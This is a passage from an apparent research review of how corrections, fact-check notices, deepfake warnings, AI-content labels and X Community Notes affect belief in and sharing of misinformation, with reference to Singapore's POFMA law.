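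In one experiment, 604 Americans read short news reports, some of which gave a false cause for an event and then corrected it. Right after the correction, people's reliance on the false cause was lower by 0.89 on a standard measure of effect size, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large, but they still relied on it more than people who had read only the correction. A week later, the correction's effect had fallen to 0.39.

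Prike and colleagues then tested scepticism about the source. They gave 276 participants corrections of claims the participants had never read. Some corrections were easy to accept, such as one about the cause of a house fire. Others sounded self-serving, such as a city spokesperson's statement that the cost of a sports arena had not caused the city's budget deficit. On rating scales, the easily accepted corrections reduced reliance on the claim (effect size 0.47), while those that sounded self-serving had no clear effect.

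In written answers, the self-serving corrections made people mention the denied cause more often. One participant reasoned that officials denied it, "so it is probably due to the sports arena". The evidence for this backfire is mixed, because it appeared in only one of the two measures. The stories also differed in other ways besides how self-serving the corrections sounded. But the credibility formula implies that the participant's reasoning was sound if officials usually deny things that are true.

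The newspaper notices in The Online Citizen's case probably reached many people who had never seen the original article. These results suggest that the notices may have protected readers who trusted the government on the subject from the claim for a while, though in the experiment with a one-week delay the benefit was gone after that week. For sceptical readers, the notices may have done nothing or raised a new suspicion.

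Huang (2017), in *A War of (Mis)Information*, ran two experiments with 631 and 799 Chinese internet users, most of them in their twenties. Some read rumours that reflected badly on the government, some also read rebuttals, and a control group read neither. The rumours reduced trust in the government. Rebuttals generally reduced belief in the rumours, but often did not restore trust unless they included solid, vivid evidence or were backed by public figures whom people considered independent.

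False good news can benefit a government even after it is corrected. In *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, Xiang and Neo (2024) gave some of their 2,236 Chinese participants false good news about the economy or air pollution, which increased support for the government. After a credible source corrected the news, trust and support were still at least as high as in the control groups. They conclude that such misinformation has strategic value for the regime.

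This result seems to conflict with the car-registration experiment, in which the government lost support when people discovered it had been wrong. People may resent a denial that proves false more than they resent exaggerated good news, because a denial is a direct assurance. Exaggeration may seem less like a lie, or people may expect it.

Ministers have little reason to use POFMA against statements that flatter them, yet corrections that go against the corrector's interest may be the most persuasive. EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*, a brief from a network of political scientists, raises this possibility based on research on American politicians. A minister who corrected an ally's exaggeration might therefore gain credibility for later corrections of critics.

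### Whether people share the claim

*Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2020) measured sharing instead of belief. During the 2019 European election campaign, the researchers showed 2,537 French Facebook users two misleading claims about the European Union by politicians from the far-right Rassemblement National. A third of the users saw only the claims, a third also had to view a fact-check that the researchers had compiled from media sources, and the rest could choose whether to view it.

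Among people who saw only the claims, 4.6% clicked a button to share them on Facebook. The rate was 2.6% among those who had to view the fact-check and 2.5% among those who could choose whether to view it, about 45% lower in both cases. These percentages correspond to roughly 39, 22 and 21 people, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. The experiment required some participants to view the fact-check, but nobody required the politicians to publish it.

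Only 39% of the people who had a choice opened the fact-check. Henry and colleagues used participants' characteristics to predict how many of those who left it unopened would have shared the claims if there had been no fact-check. Actual sharing was about 60% below the prediction. Knowing that a fact-check exists may be enough to make people hesitate, which fits the same team's later finding on Twitter that reputation and friction affect sharing more than belief does. The 60% figure is less reliable than the main result, because people decided for themselves whether to open the fact-check.

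The extra steps needed to share had a large effect of their own. Of the 302 people who said they wanted to share the claims, 82 clicked the share button, and only 21 confirmed when an unexpected page asked them to. A platform could add a confirmation step without anyone deciding what is false, but it would also slow the sharing of true posts.

When a government issues the correction, people may also share less because they are afraid. *Wedging and Chilling* (Zhang and Gao, 2025) found that official rebuttals on Weibo did not significantly change factual judgements but did reduce sharing, especially among dissidents. The French participants had no reason to fear the fact-checkers, so their reduced sharing is easier to interpret as a benefit.

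### From voluntary to compelled corrections

None of these experiments compared a legally required notice with the same notice posted voluntarily. Some findings should still apply to required notices. Readers can use evidence and a clear account of what happened whether or not a minister ordered them published. The French experiment also suggests that a short notice with a link can reduce sharing even if most people never open the link, at least when the link leads to independent fact-checks.

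A notice will probably affect belief less than corrections do in most experiments, where participants have to read them. If only 39% of readers opened a notice's link, as in France, and the rest learned nothing, the average effect of 1.29 points in the European experiment would shrink to about 0.5. A notice that states the correct facts on the page itself would avoid much of this loss.

The effect of the notice when it appears on a critic's own page is less clear. In May 2020, Vraga and Bode showed 1,596 people a simulated Facebook feed (*Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, 2021). In some versions, either the World Health Organization (WHO) or an unknown user shared a WHO graphic explaining that hot baths do not prevent COVID-19 or raise body temperature. On a 5-point scale, the graphic reduced the mistaken belief that baths raise body temperature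 by 0.40 to 0.46 points when WHO shared it and by 0.26 to 0.30 when the user did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whoever shared it, the graphic did not immediately change the belief that baths prevent infection, which many participants already rejected.

Vraga and Bode think the person who shared the graphic mattered so little because every version had WHO's name on it. A ministry's notice might likewise remain effective on someone else's page. But the user in the experiment seemed to have chosen to share the graphic, which implies agreement with it. The Online Citizen's readers, by contrast, see its rebuttal alongside the notice and know which version the publisher believes. None of the experiments described here included a reply from the person being corrected.

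A correction direction also shows the notice to the critic's own readers, who probably trust the government less than most people do. In the European experiment, distrust reduced the correction's effect only moderately, but the claim was about a statistic that anyone could look up. The effect could be weaker when a claim accuses the ministry that issued the correction, as it was for the city spokesperson's statement about the arena.

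Knowing that a correction was legally required may change how people read it. Chen and Lu's participants found denials that mentioned punishment more credible, so some readers might take a legal order as a sign that officials are sure of their facts. Others might suspect that officials have something to hide. The proportions could differ between China and Singapore, and between supporters and opponents of the same government.

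Researchers could measure the effect of compulsion by showing everyone the same posts and randomly varying what appears beside them: nothing, a voluntary correction, the same correction with a line saying the law required it, or the compelled correction with a reply from the post's author. Some of the corrected posts would have to be true, because wrong labels and false denials also persuaded people in the experiments that tested them.

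## Experiments on warnings and labels for AI-generated media

In experiments, clearly warning viewers that a video is fake usually removes only part of its effect on them. About half of the people who watched a deepfake confession after such a warning still used it to judge the speaker guilty. Labels on AI-generated posts tend to reduce belief in true posts as well as false ones.

### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

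Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) reported three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first, 175 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local official. One group then saw a warning that the next video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", followed by a one-minute deepfake in which Carter admitted taking a bribe. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

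Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. Based on participants' explanations of their ratings, 53% of the warned group judged Carter guilty at least partly because of the video, compared with 12% of the control group. The warned group also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

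The second experiment, with 275 people, included a group that watched the deepfake without a warning. Their average guilt rating was 2.14, compared with 0.62 among people who saw the warning and −0.29 in the control group, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's influence. In the third experiment, the deepfake showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The share of viewers who relied on it fell from 88% without a warning to 56% with one.

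The video also influenced people who believed the warning. Among warned viewers who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake, 54% still relied on it in the first experiment, 45% in the second and 50% in the third. These groups were small, with 30 to 52 people in each.

One possible explanation is that participants treated the confession as part of a story. Carter did not exist, so there was no real bribe to be wrong about, and filmgoers accept that a character is guilty while knowing that an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, although nothing in the written answers suggested it. An experiment with real politicians makes it less likely to be the full explanation. American participants watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol, and Dutch participants watched one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate, giving an extreme anti-immigrant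 speech. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, the videos damaged the politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 British people. In the video, an AI-generated witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Unlike a simple AI label, the warning also said that the content was "likely to be false". It reduced the video's influence, but warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

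In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even with a warning and the unflattering introduction, the video still had about half the influence it had with the respectful introduction and no warning. Discrediting the speaker would also be unfair in a real case, since the person shown in a deepfake never said the words.

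General warnings can make genuine videos less persuasive. Some of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants saw only a reminder that deepfakes exist. It lowered guilt ratings for the fake confession almost as much as the specific warning did, without making people any more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered ratings for a genuine version of the confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. A public education campaign that taught people only to be suspicious could weaken real evidence in the same way.

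### Labels about process and labels about harm

The laws in the European Union and China require process labels, which tell viewers that AI made the content. Harm labels tell viewers that the content may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading.

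The effects on belief were small. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a "False" label by 0.23 and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. Only the "Manipulated" label had a clearly stronger effect than the "AI-generated" label. In the second experiment, a label that called the image both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

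The wording of the label mattered more for sharing. The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on people's stated willingness to share the post in either experiment, while the other three labels in the first experiment all reduced it. People may share an image because it is funny or striking, even if they know AI made it. If a law is meant to slow the spread of fakes, a process label such as "AI-generated" may therefore be the wrong choice, although people's stated intentions don't always match what they do.

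Later evidence suggests that wording makes less difference to belief. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in April 2025, half with AI-generated or AI-altered images and half with genuine photographs. Participants rated whether each pictured event had happened on a scale from 0 to 1. An "AI-generated" label and a "Misleading" label each lowered the rating by about 0.09.

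However, the small print under the "Misleading" label also said that AI had generated the media. The experiment therefore shows that adding a warning of harm to an AI disclosure made little difference, but not what a harm label would do alone. It also didn't measure sharing.

Labels would probably have less effect on a real platform than any of these figures suggest, because people would be more likely to miss them. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they missed the label at first glance, even though they saw only one post. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds.

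### When the labelled post is true

Every post in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement. The experiments therefore could not show whether labels also reduce belief in true posts, which other experiments have tested.

In an early experiment, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that an AI label made 4,976 American and British participants less willing to believe or share headlines, whether the headlines were true or false. The label had about a third of the effect of a "false" label. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had produced the whole story without human help, not that the story was false.

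In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations of true and false claims with genuine and AI-generated images. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint, reports two experiments on political news posts with 11,044 people. The Debrief describes a smaller experiment on science posts with just over 400 participants.

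| Study | Effect of an AI label on belief in false posts | Effect on belief in true posts | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Lower | Lower | Lower for both |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Lower | Not tested | No clear change |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Lower | Lower | Not tested |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Lower | Lower | Lower for both |
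| Science posts, from The Debrief | Higher | Lower | Not reported |

A label can lower belief in both true and false posts without improving discernment, the gap between belief in the two. Suppose 100 people see two posts with AI-generated images, one correctly reporting that a bridge has closed and the other falsely reporting that it has collapsed. Without labels, 70 people believe the true post and 45 believe the false one, a gap of 25. With labels, 60 believe the true post and 35 believe the false one, which is the same gap. The number of correct judgements also stays the same, at 125 out of 200. A study that tested only the false post would show belief in misinformation falling by more than a fifth.

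The benefit depends on what share of labelled posts are false. If a feed had nine true posts like this for every false one, the labels would lead readers to make 10 more correct judgements about the false post and 90 fewer about the true ones.

In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, labels slightly reduced discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, from 15 percentage points to 13. Participants believed 43% of true claims without labels and 41% with them, and 28% of false claims in both cases. The labels helped with the posts they were meant for, raising the share of people who rejected false claims with AI-generated images from 82.1% to 84.9%. But they also made people doubt true claims with AI-generated images and trust false claims with genuine photographs.

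The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI-generated images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. Real posts of this kind might look more plausible than the rewritten ones. Of the participants who had seen the labels, 76% wanted them on real platforms.

*It Works When It Works*, which reports two experiments on political images, found that labels changed people's view of how an image was made but not whether they thought it was true or wanted to engage with it. The science experiment is the only one here in which a label made false posts more credible, perhaps because some readers associate AI with scientific competence. One small study is weak evidence that labels generally backfire.

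Labels may also make true content less credible without changing support for the policy it describes. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. Half saw a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a 5-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. Reading about generative AI beforehand weakened the note's effect on perceived accuracy. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when about half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the effect may be smaller now.

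### Unlabelled fakes and mislabelled photographs

Platforms leave many AI images unlabelled, and viewers may take a missing label as a sign that an image is genuine. To test this, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed each person in the label groups six AI-generated images and labelled only three. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much as labels lowered ratings of labelled images.

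Most of this increase seems to have gone to the genuine photographs, which gained 0.024, and greater belief in those is a benefit. The unlabelled fakes gained 0.011, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no gain. If that gain is real and doesn't depend on how many fakes are labelled, labelling would increase average belief in fakes only if it reached fewer than about 11% of them. The comparable threshold for sharing in Pennycook and colleagues' headline experiment was about a third. Incomplete labelling therefore looks less dangerous for AI images than incomplete fact-checking does for headlines, though one experiment isn't enough to establish this. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

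AI labels may lend more credibility to ordinary misinformation than to unlabelled fakes. In a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants were more likely to believe false claims paired with genuine photographs when other posts carried AI labels. Even a perfect labelling system would leave such posts unlabelled, and readers might take the missing label as a sign that the caption is true.

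One group in the same experiment saw labels with deliberate errors. A third of the AI-generated images had no label, and a third of the genuine photographs had one. Compared with the group whose labels were all correct, these participants were more likely to believe claims with AI-generated images, including false ones. The wrong labels on photographs had no clear effect on average, but two-thirds of the photographs had no label, which would have diluted any effect.

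A wrong warning can do more harm when it comes before a single piece of important evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky showed their deepfake warning before the genuine video of Carter's confession. The warning lowered the share of viewers who judged him guilty because of the video from 90% to 66%, and the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. By the same calculation as before, it removed 36% of the real confession's influence, compared with 63% for the accurate warning about the fake confession. The groups had fewer than 40 people each, so this difference may be due to chance.

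The wrong warning had no clear effect with the vegan influencer. Viewers may check a warning against what they see. In all three experiments, most people who recognised the deepfake mentioned something about the video itself, such as visual defects, and fewer than half mentioned the warning.

### Newer generators and AI-written arguments

The habit of looking for defects could make warnings less effective as fakes improve, because a viewer who finds none may decide that the warning is wrong. Spearing and colleagues found a hint of this when they gave the same AI-generated witness a British or an Indian accent. British participants thought the Indian-accented version was less likely to be fake and were more willing to believe its accusation, perhaps because they noticed fewer flaws in less familiar speech.

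Even studies published in 2026 used media that is now fairly old. Clark and Lewandowsky collected their last data in September 2024, and the AI-generated images in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study were circulating before April 2025. Spearing and colleagues generated their witness with Synthesia, a commercial tool that generates talking presenters. These experiments don't show how well a warning works on the most realistic video a propagandist could make in late 2026.

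AI-written arguments present a different problem, because an argument can persuade people no matter who wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written messages about policy proposals, such as making platforms liable for harmful posts. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, more than 1,500 Americans took part, and the messages moved their views by almost 10 points. Labels naming AI as the author did not reduce the shift, although most participants believed the labels.

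This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a label lowered an article's perceived accuracy without changing support for the policy. It is reasonable for support to stay the same, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote it, and a label doesn't help readers identify unsound arguments. A correction can at least identify a false figure on which the argument depends.

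Researchers do not know whether corrections work less well on synthetic falsehoods than on ordinary ones. A fair test would present the same false claim as text to one group and as a deepfake to another, then give both groups the same correction. None of the experiments above did this. *Can deepfakes manipulate us*, a review of 22 early papers, found that many did not compare the deepfake with a text version, and that the evidence that deepfakes are especially persuasive was inconclusive.

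Some studies have compared formats of misinformation without testing a correction. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that deepfake videos did not deceive people more than other fake news did. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment in which 6% of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% after a homemade audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better one from a paid service. The effects on political attitudes were modest, but better deepfakes may leave more false memories for a correction to undo.

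*Beyond Credibility*, by Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, compared a deepfake, a crudely edited video and a genuine clip in a false context, all of the same politician with the same false message. Adding a correction to such an experiment would provide the missing test of whether synthetic falsehoods resist correction more than other falsehoods. For now, there is no good evidence that they do. Deepfake warnings are only partly effective, which looks much like the continued influence effect for written falsehoods.

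### Politicians who call real scandals fake

A politician may gain a good deal by calling a real scandal fake, unlike the researchers who gave wrong warnings in the experiments above, who had nothing to gain. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians from either text or video. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as fake news or a deepfake.

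Politicians' claims that a scandal story was fake took two approaches. Some suggested that nobody can know what is real any more, and others blamed political opponents in order to rally supporters. Both approaches raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, even among voters from the other party. In one experiment, 44% of people who had read about the scandal said they would not support the politician. This fell to between 32% and 34% after a claim that the story was fake, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*.

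Calling the story fake worked better for the politician than apologising or staying silent, and at least as well as a simple denial. It did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some people may have accepted the claim as an excuse to keep supporting the politician even though they still believed the story. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain from calling the story fake.

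The claims mostly failed against video. A claim helped in only one of the two experiments that used footage, and only when the politician blamed opponents. But these experiments appeared in February 2024, when convincing fake video was much harder to make. Viewers who know that anyone can now generate a realistic clip have more reason to believe a claim that a real one is fake.

### When the government calls footage fake

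No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of a government attaching a "fake" notice to genuine footage. The warning Clark and Lewandowsky tested seemed to come from the social media platform, and they name government as one of the sources that future studies should compare. The politicians in Schiff and colleagues' research held public office, but they were defending themselves in statements that nobody was required to display.

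A ministry could have more influence than either. Its denial would appear beside the video, and the ministry could claim access to forensic tests that ordinary viewers can't repeat. But Lim's participants in Singapore followed the government's labels less than anonymous ones when many of the headlines were about the government. Viewers might be just as wary of a ministry that called footage of its own police fake.

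If a false official notice worked as well as the wrong warning on Carter's confession, about a quarter of viewers would stop treating genuine footage as proof of guilt. Moving them to "impossible to say" would be enough to protect the official in the video, even if they did not believe it was fake. A later admission that the footage was real might make future denials less credible, as it did in the Chinese car-registration experiment, but only if someone established the truth.

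In the American experiment, the fact-check that removed the politicians' gain came from someone free to contradict them. Under a law like POFMA, a minister could order a fact-checker who vouched for genuine footage to carry the government's notice, so readers would see the same official denial on both the video and the fact-checker's article.

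## Field evidence on belief and spread after a correction

When officials in Chengdu, China, announced in 2019 that parents had faked photographs of mouldy school food, people on Weibo shared less about the scandal, but the beliefs they expressed hardly changed. On X, notes that users write and rate have cut later reposts of misleading posts by roughly half. Field studies like these record what people do outside an experiment, but most don't measure belief, and those that do have to infer it from what people choose to write.

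### The rebuttal in Chengdu

On 12 March 2019, parents of pupils at the private Chengdu No. 7 Experimental High School posted photographs of mouldy bread and rotting meat that they said came from the canteen. They protested the next day, and police used tear gas. A Weibo hashtag about the school had 270 million views by that evening and was gone by the following morning, according to Sixth Tone's *Moldy Food in Sichuan School Sparks Outcry, Investigation*.

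The city responded at a press conference on 17 March. Police said three parents had forced their way into the school, ripped open packages and damaged food to photograph it. Police were investigating the three for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge they often use against protesters (China Media Project, 2019). The city also announced the principal's dismissal.

Zhang and Gao treated the rebuttal as a natural experiment, comparing behaviour before and after an event they had not arranged. Sharing fell significantly, with the largest drop among dissenters. Zhang and Gao argue that the rebuttal divided the dissenters and made the official view seem dominant, which they call a form of digital repression.

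Unchanged beliefs would be a failure only if the rebuttal was right. Investigators found mildew in one of 18 food samples and seized 22.5 kg of substandard noodles, and they were still testing three more samples for salmonella when they announced their findings. Shen, Tang and Ren (2019), in *Authorities Allege School Food-Safety 'Scandal' Based on Fake Photos*, reported that there was no way to verify the claim that the photographs were fake. Someone who still thought the canteen had a problem after the press conference was not simply misinformed.

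Propaganda officials also seem to have chosen the message before investigators announced their results. China Digital Times (2019) published a leaked instruction, dated 14 March, for media to focus on "fraudulent and false reporting". The site warns that the wording of such leaks may be inexact.

### Fading, censorship and the choice of posts

Zhang and Gao used a regression discontinuity design, which estimates an effect from a sudden change at a cutoff. In Chengdu, the cutoff was the time of the announcement. They fit one trend to the posts before it and another to the posts after it, and the gap between the trends at the cutoff is the estimated effect.

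Estimates of a correction's effect need to account for the existing trend, because scandals fade anyway. Suppose people share 800 posts on the first day and half as many on each day that follows. They would share 1,400 posts in the first three days and 175 in the next three, so a before-and-after comparison would show a fall of 88% even if a correction issued between the two periods had no effect. On the fourth day, the trend predicts 100 posts. If people share only 60, the estimated effect is a 40% fall.

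The calculation works only if the trend is right, and interest in a scandal rarely declines smoothly. Hausman and Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, warn that researchers who use time as the cutoff variable often rely on observations far from the cutoff, where other events can influence the result. Ignoring how one day's activity affects the next, as when posts lead to reposts, can also bias the estimates. Hausman and Rapson consider the method closer to a before-and-after event study than to a true regression discontinuity.

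Censorship is harder to rule out than fading. The hashtag disappeared three days before the press conference, so its removal can't by itself explain a sudden drop on 17 March. But the data may not distinguish people who stopped posting from people whose posts censors removed. If censors deleted more of the critical posts after the official explanation came out, sharing would appear to fall most among dissenters, which is the pattern Zhang and Gao found.

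The result on beliefs is less vulnerable to these problems. Suppose 60 of 100 people posting before the rebuttal doubted the official account, and 30 of those doubters then stopped posting. The share of doubters would drop from 60% to 43% without anyone changing their mind. Fear of the police would also push the remaining posts towards the official view. Both biases would make a rebuttal look more persuasive than it was, so the small change in expressed beliefs is fairly good evidence that this rebuttal persuaded few people, provided that the text analysis could detect a change.

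Changing the assumed trend can't separate the effect of the rebuttal from that of the other news at the press conference. Some people may have stopped posting because police were investigating three parents, and others because the principal's dismissal satisfied them. Under POFMA, by contrast, the person who received the order faces the threat of prosecution, and readers in Singapore don't usually learn of a new police investigation from the notice.

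### Official falsehoods in a Singapore chat group

The closest field data from Singapore show how often people repeated officially corrected claims, but they don't test the effects of the corrections. For *Is this pofma?*, Ng and Loke (2020) collected messages from a public Telegram group of more than 10,000 members about COVID-19. Between 24 January and 8 March 2020, the Ministry of Health and the government's fact-checking site listed 17 corrections. Six of the 17 false claims appeared in the group, in 18 text messages, six images, three links and one video.

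Ng and Loke report that the claims appeared in 0.05% of all messages. That figure matches a count of only the 18 text messages. Counting all 28 items among the 37,285 messages they analysed gives about 0.08%. Both figures probably understate how often the claims came up, because they searched only within two days before or after each correction but divided by the number of messages from the whole period.

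The people who mentioned the claims were mostly sceptical. One asked whether a restaurant in a shopping centre really had a case. In about 0.4% of messages, members asked whether something was fake. Within months of the law taking effect, members were also using its name, "POFMA", as slang, for example as a verb. They did so 63 times, more than twice as often as they posted the falsehoods in the study.

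This does not show that the corrections worked, because the claims may have been rare before officials acted, and a member who believed one might have shared it with family on WhatsApp instead of in a group of thousands. Ng and Loke also think that Telegram users in Singapore are mostly under 65, while research on Facebook found that people over 65 were the most likely to share misinformation. The official list leaves out any falsehood that officials missed or chose not to correct.

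### How users' notes reduce sharing

Researchers know much more about Community Notes, X's system for letting volunteers add context to misleading posts, than about state-mandated corrections. Other volunteers rate each proposed note, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. No official or court orders the note, and the post's author can't refuse it.

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023. All had at least one proposed note, but X displayed a note on only 6,757. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a displayed note. They chose the weights so that the average matched the noted post's history of views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment the note appeared.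 They then estimated the note's effect as any later difference between the post and its control.

After a note appeared, reposts were 46.1% lower than in the control, likes 44.1% lower, replies 21.9% lower and views 13.5% lower. Over the posts' full lifespan, reposts were only 11.6% lower and views 5.5% lower, because much of the activity came before the note.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) used a different method on 237,677 posts and estimated that notes reduced spread by 62.0%. Its estimates for the months that Slaughter and colleagues covered range from 46% to 55%, so the two methods give largely similar results. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete their posts.

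Speed made a large difference, as the estimates from Slaughter and colleagues show when they divide the noted posts into four equal groups.

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get a note quickly may differ from those that get one late, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. The figures are still discouraging for POFMA, whose orders took 6.25 days on average in the first five years. Even the most common delay, one day, falls near the start of the third group. Delay matters somewhat less on Facebook because posts there stay active longer.

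Late notes on X nevertheless reached more people than the timing formula would predict from the half-life of a typical tweet. Estimates from Slaughter and colleagues imply that noted posts had about 41% of their views still to come when the note appeared, even though half of the notes took more than 23 hours to appear. Posts that attract notes probably keep drawing views for much longer than most posts do.

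These results cover only sharing, and Slaughter and colleagues caution that people may have become less willing to support a post publicly while still agreeing with it. Zhang and Gao found something similar in Chengdu, though a parent under police investigation there had much more to fear than an X user does.

### When a correction draws attention

A notice can bring new readers to a claim that people had almost stopped discussing. In the slowest quarter of Slaughter and colleagues' sample, where notes took more than 47 hours to appear, views grew 13.6% more than in the synthetic controls and replies 27.0% more. Likes grew 22.2% less, so the extra attention probably didn't reflect approval. Posts with few reposts before the note often gained a few afterwards.

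This is a reason for ministers to leave old or obscure posts alone. An order issued after a week may do little to stop reposts and may still start a new argument. An order also attracts news coverage that a note on X seldom gets, especially when the recipient publicly refuses to comply, so the increase could be larger in Singapore. The forty reposts after Annamalai's refusal fit this explanation, but there is nothing to compare them with.

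The POFMA Office's public count contains no view figures, so it can't show how orders affect a post's spread. Platforms could provide hourly views and shares for each corrected post, and researchers could compare them with similar posts that received no order, as Slaughter and colleagues did on X. Researchers would also need to count searches for the author's name and copies on other platforms, because an order that moved readers from Facebook to Telegram would otherwise look like a success.

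### Why most notes never appear

X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to figures that Laprevotte (2026) cites in *Needs More Ratings*. Meta, which adopted a similar system in 2025, has published 6% of proposed notes and considers the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

Part of the delay comes from how X scores notes. Its main model predicts each rating as μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ, where μ is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is, and *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. A note needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and must pass several other checks. If only one political side likes the note, the model attributes most of that support to matching viewpoints, and *i*ₙ stays low.

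The model also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. If *k* is the number of ratings and *r* is the average approval left after subtracting the other terms, then the note's score is *i*ₙ = *r* × *k*/(*k* + 8.97). A note with 10 ratings needs an *r* of 0.76 to reach 0.40, but a note with 50 needs only 0.47. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published, but it also delays good notes. Laprevotte found 178,783 unpublished notes whose ratings were good enough but too few. Of those at least 180 days old, 69% received no more ratings from qualified raters after their third day.

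Writing the note also takes time. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours until someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict. About 88% of the notes never received a verdict. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that ordinary users respond much faster, with a median of 0.1 hours (about six minutes) to the first reply that corrected a post with reasons or evidence, compared with 9.7 hours to the first note. An official office could use such replies as an early warning, but they would also direct its attention to posts that merely annoy people.

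Professional fact-checkers are often even slower. Laprevotte cites research on the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median fact-check appeared four days after a false story began to spread.

Few posts display a note, so the total effect is much smaller than the effect on a single post. In Slaughter and colleagues' sample, 17% of posts with a proposed note had one displayed, and those posts lost 11.6% of their reposts. If all the posts had been equally popular, the notes would have prevented about 2% of reposts across the sample. Including misleading posts for which nobody proposed a note would lower the figure further, but nobody knows how many there are.

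The requirement for agreement also makes notes a poor guide to how compelled notices would perform. A note is published only after it has persuaded people on both sides, whereas a minister can order a notice that half the country rejects. Notes may work well partly because the system never publishes the divisive ones. But the requirement may also block an accurate correction of a claim that one political side wants to believe, while an official notice would still appear.

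### Notes on AI-generated images and video

Volunteers on X are slower to challenge AI-generated media than other misleading images and video, but they agree about it more often. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts from X, dating from January 2021 to January 2026. They sorted the posts into AI-generated media, edited media and genuine media with a misleading caption.

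The median AI-generated video received its first note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for a genuine video with a misleading caption. Raters reached a verdict on at least one note for 36% of the AI-generated videos and 30% of the miscaptioned ones. For images, the delay was similar, but the difference in verdict rates was only two percentage points.

Raters may agree more easily on whether a clip is AI-generated because the question is narrower. They can look for visual defects or trace the clip to an AI tool, while deciding whether a caption is misleading may require them to judge a political event.

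However, this dataset includes a post only if someone has written a note about its image or video, so it omits fakes that nobody recognised. The AI-generated posts in it are therefore probably easier to identify than those outside it. Chrysidis and colleagues also found that software became worse at telling AI-generated images from genuine ones as generators improved. Raters who rely on visible defects may have the same trouble.

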